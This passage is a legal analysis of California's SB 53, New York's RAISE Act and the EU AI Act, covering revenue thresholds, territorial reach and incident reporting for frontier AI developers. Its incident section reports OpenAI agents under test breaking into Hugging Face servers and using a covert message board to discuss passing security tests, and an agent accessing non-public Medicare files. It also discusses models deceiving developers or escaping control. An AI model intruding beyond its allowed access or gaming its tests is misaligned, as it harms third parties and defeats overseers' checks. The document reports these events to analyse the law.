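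Accounting choices can determine whether a foreign group close to the threshold exceeds it. Revenue of 700 billion won is about $519 million at 1,350 won to the dollar but only $483 million at 1,450, and the Act does not specify an exchange rate. It also does not explain how to treat sales within a group. If a lab and its parent each have revenue of $300 million, and $150 million of the combined total comes from sales to each other, their separate revenues add up to $600 million, but consolidated accounts would show $450 million. The phrase "collectively had annual gross revenues" could support either figure.

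### Three foreign labs

Suppose three labs outside the United States have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so all three meet the definition of a frontier developer.

#### A lab with a controlling parent

The first lab had $90 million in revenue last year, and the parent that controls it had $3 billion. Their combined revenue was up to $3.09 billion, so the lab is a large frontier developer. The parent's revenue counts even though the parent sells ships and has never trained a model. The duties fall on the lab, not the parent, because counting the parent's revenue does not make the parent a frontier developer.

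Under the more natural reading of the Act, the revenue that a developer's current affiliates earned last year counts, even if they became affiliates only this year. A lab whose parent bought it this year could argue that the two were not affiliates when the parent earned the money, and the wording leaves some room for that argument.

#### A lab with a large minority investor

Another lab also earned $90 million. Its only wealthy investor has revenue of $3 billion, but owns a fifth of the shares and cannot direct the lab's decisions. The investor is not an affiliate, so the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. The answer could change if the investor could appoint most of the board, or if a contract let it decide which models the lab trains.

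Whether Moonshot AI meets SB 53's revenue test could depend on who controls it. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million and that its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Those companies' revenue would count only if they controlled Moonshot, and backing a company does not by itself give them control. Recurring revenue is also the wrong measure, because it projects current sales over a year, while SB 53 uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year. If Moonshot's own revenue passed $500 million during 2026, it would meet the test from 1 January 2027.

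#### A lab with no revenue

The last lab has sold nothing and has no affiliates with revenue, so it cannot be a large frontier developer, however much compute it uses. Money from investors is not revenue in the ordinary sense, so the lab could raise $2 billion and spend it all on training without qualifying.

The result is less certain if a foreign government owns the lab. Companies under common control are affiliates, so on a literal reading the lab would be an affiliate of the government's oil company and railways. The New York State Senate text defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation, which seems to exclude the government itself but not the companies it owns. SB 53 does not define "person". A court might be reluctant to add up the revenue of every state-owned company in a country, but neither statute prevents it.

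### Does a worldwide revenue test imply worldwide reach?

The Attorney General could argue that the legislature had whole companies in mind, wherever they operate, because it counted all their revenue. The legislature could have counted only sales in California, or also required that companies do business there, as it did in SB 253, its 2023 climate disclosure law for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify that a person "is covered" by its definitions, which suggests that anyone who meets them is covered.

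A foreign developer has better arguments. The revenue test identifies companies that can afford the extra paperwork, and worldwide revenue is the sensible measure of that. SB 53 describes the definition's aim as covering "well-resourced frontier developers". The EU's AI Act likewise bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover but applies its duties for models only to those that enter the EU market.

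The structure of SB 53 also supports the foreign developer's position. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents whatever their revenue, so the revenue test cannot determine where those duties apply. It would be odd if the same test implicitly extended the duties specific to large frontier developers to the whole world.

New York's law contains the same revenue test and a separate clause on its territorial scope, so a legislature can use the test without treating it as an answer to the territorial question. But New York wrote its version later, so it isn't evidence of what California intended. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) advises companies that do business in California. That is a sensible assumption about who needs the advice, but SB 53 does not make doing business in California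 a condition of coverage.

The test's lack of any reference to location is therefore weak evidence that it applies worldwide. Courts would still start from the presumption against extraterritoriality, and having $3 billion does not by itself connect a lab to California.

### Why size affects enforcement

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the lab with the minority investor and the lab with no revenue cannot incur it, even if they have offices in San Francisco and clearly break the law.

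For the lab with the controlling parent, a single maximum penalty of $1 million would be about 1.1% of its own revenue but only 0.03% of the group's. The legislature counted a parent's revenue in the test for whether a lab is large, but did not raise the maximum penalty for richer groups.

The Attorney General might be able to pursue a smaller developer under another law. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, allows the Attorney General to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately spared smaller companies from penalties under SB 53, and that using another statute would defeat that choice. A foreign developer could add that the unfair competition law has territorial limits, which the California Supreme Court applied in *Sullivan*. No court has decided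 whether a breach of SB 53 can support an unfair competition claim.

### New York's test and possible changes in California

Morrison Foerster confirms that New York uses the same revenue test, so each of the three labs would get the same result on size in both states, unless New York's definition of a person changes it.

New York may be able to settle some of the accounting questions sooner, because its new office could make rules on how to convert foreign currency or identify control. The office will also have information about ownership, because a privately held large frontier developer that files a disclosure statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A 5% stake would not normally give an investor control, but the list would help the office decide which owners to examine.

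California has no equivalent power to clarify its definitions by regulation. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the legislature replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Under the earlier figure, a frontier developer with $200 million in annual revenue would have been large even without affiliates.

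The California Department of Technology had not yet filed its first recommendations as of August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to the legislature. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a foreign developer meets a computing threshold if it publishes neither its parameter count nor its training data.

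The Department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If it recommended the EU's figure of 10^25 and the legislature adopted it, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco would meet California's definition of a frontier developer, based on Epoch AI's 2025 estimates.

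## What connection with New York does the RAISE Act require?

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state (section 1425 as amended; New York State Senate, 2026). Any one of these three links is enough, and the Act sets no minimum for "in part". A developer has no duties under the Act for a frontier model with none of these links, even if it has billions of dollars in revenue. The amendment, chapter 96 of the state's laws of 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has interpreted the clause.

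### "Developed"

The Act does not define development, but it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the computing used to train a model. If a Seoul company pre-trains a model at home and its researchers in Manhattan then fine-tune it, the company has developed the model partly in New York. The Act applies even if the company has no customers in New York and never releases the model.

Smaller contributions are harder to judge. An engineer who writes training code from her Brooklyn apartment is developing part of the model in the ordinary sense. A New York contractor whose staff rank the model's answers for reinforcement learning might argue that it only supplies data. But the Act's definition of deployment mentions giving a third party access for the purpose of "developing" a model, so the legislature evidently thought outsiders could take part in development.

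Keeping a copy of the weights in New York is probably not enough to bring a model under the Act. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, but section 1425 leaves out storage. An unused backup on a server in Buffalo does not fit any of that section's three verbs.

### "Deployed"

New York uses California's definition of "deploy", including the exception for development and evaluation. A company in Seoul that sells a subscription to someone in Albany has deployed its model in New York, wherever its servers are. A chatbot that accepts users from anywhere is probably covered once a New Yorker can sign up, because the wording does not require the company to target New Yorkers. A company that blocks users in New York can argue that it has not made the model available there, even if a few people bypass the block.

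The Act is less clear about a model that another company brings into New York. Suppose the Seoul company makes its model available only in Brazil, but a software company in São Paulo builds it into an accounting assistant and sells the assistant to bookkeepers in New York. Section 1425 does not specify who must deploy the model, and the São Paulo company has made it available in New York as part of its product. The Act has no equivalent of the European Commission's rule that a developer can pass its duties to the other company by clearly excluding the territory. A contractual ban on sales in New York would help the developer show that it did not deploy the model there itself, but might not keep the model outside the Act.

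Giving a laboratory in Manhattan access to an unreleased model to test it for dangerous capabilities does not deploy the model, because the exception for evaluation applies. Testing alone is not development either, since the exception lists "developing" and "evaluating" as alternatives. But the exception covers only deployment, so the model is still operating in New York if the laboratory runs the weights on its own computers. If the laboratory instead sends questions to a server in Seoul, the developer has a good argument that the model has no link with the state.

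The Act could discourage developers from cooperating with New York's testing programme. In November 2026 Governor Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models independently. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre will use computers from Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private partnership. The Act exempts the Empire AI consortium, but not the developers whose models run on its computers. A foreign company that gave the centre its weights might therefore bring a model with no other connection to New York within the Act. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that, and the state could prevent it by making a rule for such tests.

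### "Operating"

Morrison Foerster paraphrases the last verb, "operating", as "operated", which suggests that somebody must be running the model. "Operating" describes what the model does, regardless of who runs it. If a bank in Manhattan downloads a foreign model's weights and runs them on its own servers, the model is operating in New York even if its developer doesn't know the bank is using it.

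The Act does not specify whether a model operates where the computers running it are located or where it acts. This matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by controlling other software. Suppose a customer in Seoul uses an agent running on a server there to manage the computers in its warehouse in Queens, and the developer has not supplied the model to anyone in New York. The developer could argue that the model operates only in Seoul, because the Act's definition of an AI model separates the model's own work, which is working out how to generate outputs, from the "physical or virtual environments" those outputs can "influence". The Attorney General could answer that the Act's reference to a model operating "in part" in New York implies that a model can operate in more than one place, and that an agent controlling a warehouse all day is doing part of its work there.

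The Attorney General's argument is reasonable for the warehouse but goes too far if any contact with a New York computer is enough. An agent in Seoul that orders a book from a shop in Manhattan also acts on a New York system. If that counted, almost no developer could keep a web-browsing agent outside the Act, and the word "only" in section 1425 would exclude very little. A court might distinguish between controlling a computer in New York and sending it an ordinary request, but the Act does not make that distinction.

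If the company's staff train a model in Seoul, run it on servers there and use it only for work in Korea, the model has none of the three links to New York. Section 1425 therefore excludes it from the law, and its developer does not need the presumption against extraterritoriality that it would have to rely on in California.

### The link belongs to the model

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that a headquarters outside New York does not automatically exclude a company. A headquarters in Manhattan does not automatically bring a company's models under the Act either, because section 1425 concerns where the model is, not where the company is. A New York company could keep a model outside the Act if a separate team in Norway designed and trained it and nobody deployed or ran it in New York, but not if staff in Manhattan chose the model's design or monitored its training.

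Once a model has a link with New York, the Act covers more than the model's activity in the state. If a company in Seoul sells a model to a single customer in Albany, the company's framework must also address the catastrophic risks of using that model internally in Seoul. Section 1425 determines which models the Act covers but does not exclude a covered model's risks because they arise outside New York.

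### One model in New York and another abroad

Suppose a large frontier developer in Seoul sells one frontier model in New York and has trained a more powerful one that only its engineers in Seoul use. The Act probably requires nothing of the company for the more powerful model, but each duty needs to be checked separately.

#### The framework

The company must publish a framework that applies to its "frontier models". In California's law, the same phrase arguably covers all the models of a developer doing business in the state. In New York, section 1425 limits the phrase to models with a link to the state. The Attorney General could argue that the model on sale brings the whole company within the Act, so its framework must cover every model it has trained. But that reading would apply to companies a test that the legislature wrote for models.

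If the company uses one framework for both states, it may describe the Seoul model in it anyway. New York can penalise a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework. The company could argue that section 1425 also limits this duty, so a breach involving only the Seoul model would not violate New York's law. The company would be safer specifying in the framework which commitments apply to which models.

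The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk has the same limit. If the company falsely told New York officials that the Seoul model was harmless, it could argue that the RAISE Act did not cover the statement. That defence would fail if the statement also misled the officials about the model on sale. Other laws against deception could still apply, because the Act preserves remedies under existing law.

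#### Summaries of internal risk

The company must summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its "frontier models". The summaries would have to cover internal use of the model on sale, even if that use took place only in Seoul, but not internal use of the more powerful model. If the company assessed both models together, it could probably leave out findings that concerned only the more powerful one.

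That would change if the company gave staff in a New York office access to the more powerful model. This would not count as deploying the model, because the staff are not a third party in the ordinary sense. But if they used it to improve its successor, they might be developing the successor partly in New York, and the more powerful model might be operating there, even with its servers in Seoul. The company could avoid both arguments by blocking access from its New York office.

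Engadget notes that the RAISE Act "won't plug the hole on unreleased models" in the state's testing programme, which can study only what companies disclose publicly. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Even officials receive no information about a model with no link to New York.

#### The disclosure statement

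Selling the older model in New York is enough to require the company to have a disclosure statement. The Act requires the statement to describe the company, not its models, so it need not mention the more powerful model. If the company stopped deploying the older model and had no other frontier model in the state, it would not need a current statement.

#### When the two models share an origin

These answers assume that the company trained the two models separately. If it instead made the more powerful model by further training the one on sale in Seoul, the Attorney General could argue that the result is only a version of a model already deployed in New York. The Act's reference to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" gives this argument some support. The company could reply that the Act requires a new transparency report only when it deploys the modified version,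 and that it has not deployed this one anywhere. The Act has no equivalent of the European Commission's view that everything built on one large pre-training run is the same model.

### Distilled models

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, usually using the larger model's answers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had a separate test for distilled models. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar or equivalent to the larger model's and the computing for its training cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final definition leaves distilled models out, but a distilled model can still be a frontier model if its own training took more than 10^26 operations.

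Under this change and section 1425, a foreign developer can sell a capable model in New York without having any duties under the Act. Suppose the company in Seoul trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it at home and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25 operations. It sells only the smaller model in New York. The large model is a frontier model, so the company is a frontier developer, but the Act does not apply to that model because it has no link to the state. The Act does not apply to the smaller model either, because it is not a frontier model.

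The Attorney General might try to add the large model's computing to the smaller model's total. The Act counts the original training run and any modifications that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". That wording would support including the large model's training run if the company made the smaller model by cutting parts out of the large one and retraining the rest. It fits much less well if the smaller model was trained from scratch on the large model's answers.

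The same plan would work less well in California or the EU. California has no clause like section 1425, so the state could argue that a company doing business there must cover the large model in its framework. In the EU, the smaller model would exceed the 10^25 threshold on its own.

### The university exemption

Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models. MultiState notes that California's law has no such exemption.

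The exemption covers only institutions in New York, so a university in Seoul or Boston cannot use it. If such a university trained a frontier model and let New Yorkers use it, the Act would apply. The university might even count as a large frontier developer, since the revenue test does not distinguish tuition fees from sales. The EU's research exclusion, by contrast, does not depend on where the institution is.

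The exemption also does not extend to a university's partners. If a research group at a New York university fine-tuned the Seoul company's model in a joint project, the university would be exempt, but the company might then have a model developed partly in New York.

Under the December 2025 agreement on the amendments, a university would keep its exemption only if it did not later transfer the intellectual property to a commercial entity, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know*. The final text has no such condition. This may leave a gap, because a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company that bought a finished model from a New York university and sold it unchanged would not fit that definition, and the university would be exempt for its research.

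### Registering with the state

The Act's registration duty has its own territorial test. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This duty applies only if the developer itself does one of those things in New York, whereas section 1425 requires only that the model be developed, deployed or operating in the state. If the São Paulo company takes the Seoul model to New York without the developer's help, the Act may cover the model even though its developer has no duty to register.

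The version of the Act published by the New York State Senate requires the statement to give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least 50%;
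- three contacts, including one responsible for receiving officials' questions.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. A foreign developer with no office in New York would still have to file if it sold a frontier model there.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. The National Law Review reports that the department directs large frontier developers operating in New York to register by 1 January 2027. A developer that begins operating there later must file a statement first. For example, if it plans to have researchers in Manhattan fine-tune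 a frontier model in June 2027, it must file before they begin, even if the launch is a year away.

A developer unsure whether the Act applies to it could register as a precaution, but this would be a greater burden than appointing a representative in the EU. DIGIT must publish a list of developers that have filed, so the public and other regulators would see the developer's name. The developer would also have to pay towards the cost of running the scheme. The Act divides this cost among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

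It is unclear how firmly New York will pursue companies that fail to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state may take action against them, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

### What the new office can clarify

Section 1429 lets DIGIT make rules to implement the Act. DIGIT could define "operating", explain how much development counts as "in part", or protect developers that send their weights to a New York laboratory for testing. It could not remove the territorial limit, because that limit is in the statute.

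WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the new office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. By late November the department had issued guidance on filing dates. According to the National Law Review, it requires summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The statute also allows another reasonable schedule if the office agrees.

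The National Law Review's guide mentions no regulation that interprets the three verbs. It repeats the statutory test and advises companies to keep a memorandum of their connections with New York. A foreign developer's memorandum might list where its engineers work, where its servers are and which customers can access each model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so foreign developers can expect the guidance to grow. A separate bill on the New York State Senate website would require the office to review its regulations every year and update them for technical advances, safety incidents and gaps in the rules.

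### Protection from a constitutional challenge

MultiState suggests that section 1425 could help protect the Act from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that obstruct trade with other states or countries. The section does answer the common complaint that a state is regulating models with no connection to it, because the Act does not apply to models that have no connection with New York.

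The protection the clause gives depends on how courts read its verbs. If a model is "operating" in New York whenever one of its agents visits a website there, the clause excludes little foreign activity that the Act would otherwise cover. That is one reason to expect courts to read the word more narrowly, and their preference for readings that avoid constitutional disputes is another.

The clause does not answer the argument that several state laws together burden trade too heavily. New York's requirements are close to California's, but The Paypers notes that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 adds independent audits. A developer that sells in all three states could object to the combined burden even though its model is clearly linked to New York.

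## Must incidents outside California, New York or the EU be reported?

None of the three laws limits incident reports to harm inside its own territory. A San Francisco developer must report a qualifying incident in Sydney, and from January 2027 a Seoul developer must report the same incident if its model has a link with New York. The EU duty depends on whether the model is on the EU market. In practice, the laws' narrow definitions of an incident exclude far more events than geography does, as two incidents involving OpenAI agents in 2026 illustrate.

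### California's four categories

The four categories of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's text require different degrees of harm:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if death or injury results, so theft alone is not enough.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion exclude smaller disasters. A fall in share prices is not property damage.
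3. Loss of control of a model counts if it injures even one person.
4. A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the categories specifies where the harm must occur. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone in Norway, the incident meets the third category just as it would in California. The state's reporting mechanism must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use, but the statute does not require it to collect the location.

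The question about internal use would be pointless if such use could not lead to a reportable incident. It therefore counts against excluding unreleased models, even though the legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which might suggest that only released models matter.

The incident must involve one of the developer's own frontier models. On a literal reading, an accident early in a training run does not have to be reported if the model has not yet passed 10^26 operations. The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold but does not require it.

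The presumption against extraterritoriality probably protects a developer with no connection to California. Its position would be weaker if its model injured someone in Los Angeles, because the matter would then have a connection to the state. The developer could still argue that the Act regulates reporting, and that any failure to report happened in Seoul.

### Deadlines and recipients in California

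SB 53 requires developers to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but does not define discovery. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but the Act sets no minimum standard for monitoring. A developer that monitors its models poorly may therefore never discover an incident.

The 24-hour report of an imminent danger goes to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident and as required by law". That authority need not be in California. If a model run from San Francisco were endangering factory workers in Norway, the Norwegian police would be more useful to notify than the Sacramento police.

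The words "as required by law" are unclear. They could mean that the developer must disclose the danger only if another law requires it, but the 24-hour rule would then have almost no effect. A cautious developer would treat the rule as a separate duty and still file the 15-day report, because the Act does not state that one replaces the other.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm to have already happened. A developer that learns its model is about to injure someone for the first time does not have to report this under the rule unless the model has also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

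Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the California Office of Emergency Services' page on the law. The Act does not limit this to Californians, so the injured nurse in Oslo could file a report. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

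The Act lets the office and the Attorney General pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, so the authorities in the country where the harm occurred might never receive the report.

### New York's 72 hours

The four incident categories in the New York State Senate's text do not name a place either. Its 72-hour period can start with either a determination that an incident has occurred or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has.

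Suppose engineers in Seoul see alarming logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that are enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Investigators confirm the incident at 5 p.m. on Thursday. If the reporting period began when the engineers saw the logs, it ended on Thursday morning, before the investigators had finished. If it began when the investigators confirmed the incident, the developer has until Sunday afternoon. The Act does not specify which event counts, but a court would probably choose the earlier one, because otherwise a developer could gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

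In California, the same developer would have until 16 March to report the incident if it discovered it on Monday. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ensure that their internal procedures let them distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline.

#### Incidents abroad involving a model linked to New York

Once a model has a link with New York, its developer very probably must report incidents that happen abroad. The territorial clause limits which models the Act covers, but the reporting duty extends to "any critical safety incident" concerning those models. If a Seoul company sells its model in Albany and then loses control of it in Busan, and someone there is injured as a result, the company would have to report the incident to New York.

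A failure in Busan may reveal a fault in the model that people in Albany are using. New York therefore has a reason to want the report even if, as the company could argue, the legislature wanted to protect only New Yorkers.

New York's law covers models developed or operating in the state, as well as those made available there. A developer could therefore have to report an incident involving a model that researchers in Manhattan helped to train, even if nobody outside the company had ever used the model. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers that make their models available in New York.

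The wording can also produce harsh results. If a São Paulo company brings the Seoul model into New York without telling the model's developer, the developer may have 72 hours to report the Busan injury to a state it has never dealt with. A thief who ran stolen weights on a server in Buffalo could create the same duty, because the model would be operating in New York. A court might avoid such results by requiring that the developer itself have some connection with the state, but no court has ruled on this.

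It is also unclear whether a company must report an incident that happened before the model had any link with New York. Suppose the injury in Busan happened in February 2027 and the company first sold the model in New York in June. The Act did not apply to the model in February, and it does not require developers to report past incidents when they enter the state. The company therefore probably has nothing to report, unless the incident is still going on.

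New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase is broader than California's list and could include a regulator in South Korea.

### Serious incidents under the EU Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

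- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers many events that the American definitions leave out, since serious harm to property can amount to far less than $1 billion. But it has no equivalent of the deception category, so a model that deceives its developer without harming anyone would generally not cause a serious incident.

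Because Article 3(49) refers to AI systems and Article 55 concerns models, the natural reading of the two together is that a provider must report harm from systems built on its model. Recital 115 is slightly broader, referring to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", which could include an accident during training or testing.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is better read as covering incidents outside the EU, because a model that causes a death in Brazil could cause another in Portugal. In the Act's definition of a serious incident, only the item on EU law refers to the Union. The Commission could point out that Article 55 requires reports to the AI Office without specifying where the incident must occur. A provider could argue that Article 55 is limited to incidents in the EU, like Article 73, the Act's separate rule for high-risk systems. Article 73 requires reports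 to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, which implies that it occurred in the EU. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

If a model is not on the EU market, its developer is not its provider and has nothing to report under Article 55, even if the model harms someone in the EU. But the developer could have to report incidents involving an unreleased version of a model already on the EU market if both come from the same large pre-training run.

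The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories fixed deadlines for an initial report, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved in an incident.

| Rules | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | An appropriate authority | 24 hours from discovering the danger |
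| RAISE Act, ordinary report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| EU Act | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | As under the EU Act | 2 days |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | As under the EU Act | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | As under the EU Act | 10 days |
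| EU Code, other serious harm | As under the EU Act | 15 days |

The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not appear in Article 3(49). For a provider that has not signed the Code, a breach counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the servers of the model repository Hugging Face. That year, an OpenAI agent also gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

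| Legal category | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights causing death or injury | Not met: no known injury | Not met: no known injury |
| Catastrophic risk that materialised | Not met: no known harm on that scale | Not met: no known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | Not met: no known injury | Not met: no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Only if the agent deceived OpenAI and showed increased catastrophic risk |
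| Serious incident in the EU | Possible | Unlikely |

The first four rows apply to both states' definitions, but New York's law was not yet in force in July, so it could not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident.

#### Hugging Face

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that three of California's categories do not cover the intrusion and that it is unclear whether the fourth does. There is some evidence of deception. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that an outside investigation found the agents had used a covert message board to discuss ways to pass security tests.

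The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. A test of hacking is not necessarily a test of deception, so the exception may not apply even if OpenAI argues that this happened during an evaluation.

The final element is harder to establish. The deception must have demonstrated a materially increased risk of harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks as one kind of conduct, but breaking into one company's servers does not by itself show that an attack could cause $1 billion in damage.

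California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. His view does not bind a court, but it makes a penalty for failing to report unlikely.

In the EU, the answer depends partly on which model was responsible. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the released model was on the EU market and took part in the attack, OpenAI was its provider. Unless both models came from the same large pre-training run, OpenAI could argue that it was not a provider of the unreleased model and that the AI Act excludes testing before market entry.

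The Commission would also have to identify one of the harms in Article 3(49). Damage to Hugging Face's systems might be serious harm to property, and access to Europeans' personal data might involve a breach of EU data protection law. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within the Code's scope.

#### Australian Medicare

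Access to files on a health portal does not fit any of the three American incident categories that require harm, unless it leads to injury or enormous damage. This is true whether the portal is in Australia or Sacramento.

The incident fits the EU definition poorly too. Reading files does not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and EU law does not normally protect an Australian patient's records held by an Australian agency. If the agent's model was on the EU market, OpenAI might still have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

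#### Is there any record of a report?

No report to California or the EU about either incident appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI filed none, because California keeps such reports confidential. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Mission Local attributes the public details of the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI and outside investigators, not to a state filing.

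### Lawsuits and proposed changes after the Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. CBS News also reports a public nuisance claim. Neither account mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

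Bonta's suit could show how California courts treat harm outside the state, since KALW describes Hugging Face as based in New York. The suit is about how OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, ran its tests. That focus helps Bonta under *Sullivan*, in which the California Supreme Court asked where the unlawful conduct took place. But winning would not widen SB 53's definition of an incident.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description, and so would the Medicare incident if the agent was in training or under evaluation. The proposal does not depend on where the third party is, but as quoted it would require developers to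 monitor for such conduct, not to report it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi also expects many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm "within their borders". Requiring such reports would make the place of harm a trigger for reporting, which none of the three laws does.

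### Training, harm and discovery in different places

Commentary on AI incidents often places them where the developer is based. For example, the web page title of *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) refers to a "rogue AI hack in California", although the victim was based in New York and its servers may have been elsewhere.

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model in Norway, the model injures someone in Sydney, and the company's engineers in Singapore notice first.

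Training the model in Norway does not connect it with New York. The company still has its duty in California because its managers work there. If the company has placed the model on the EU market, the place of training is irrelevant under EU law.

The injury in Sydney can make the incident reportable under all three laws, and where it happened does not affect whether the company must report it. The location matters mainly in an emergency, when the Australian police may be the appropriate authority to tell within 24 hours.

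The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, whether in Singapore or San Francisco, not from when the victim does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. OpenAI's technical report dates that connection to 20 July. If the intrusion had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file.

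The statutes do not specify when an employee's knowledge becomes the company's. If the engineers in Singapore work for a subsidiary, the parent could argue that it discovered nothing until they told it. That argument would be weak if the parent had put them in charge of monitoring the model. If their knowledge counts as the parent's, a weekend's delay in passing on the news could make the report late under New York's 72-hour rule.

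## Are frontier lab employees who work abroad protected as whistleblowers?

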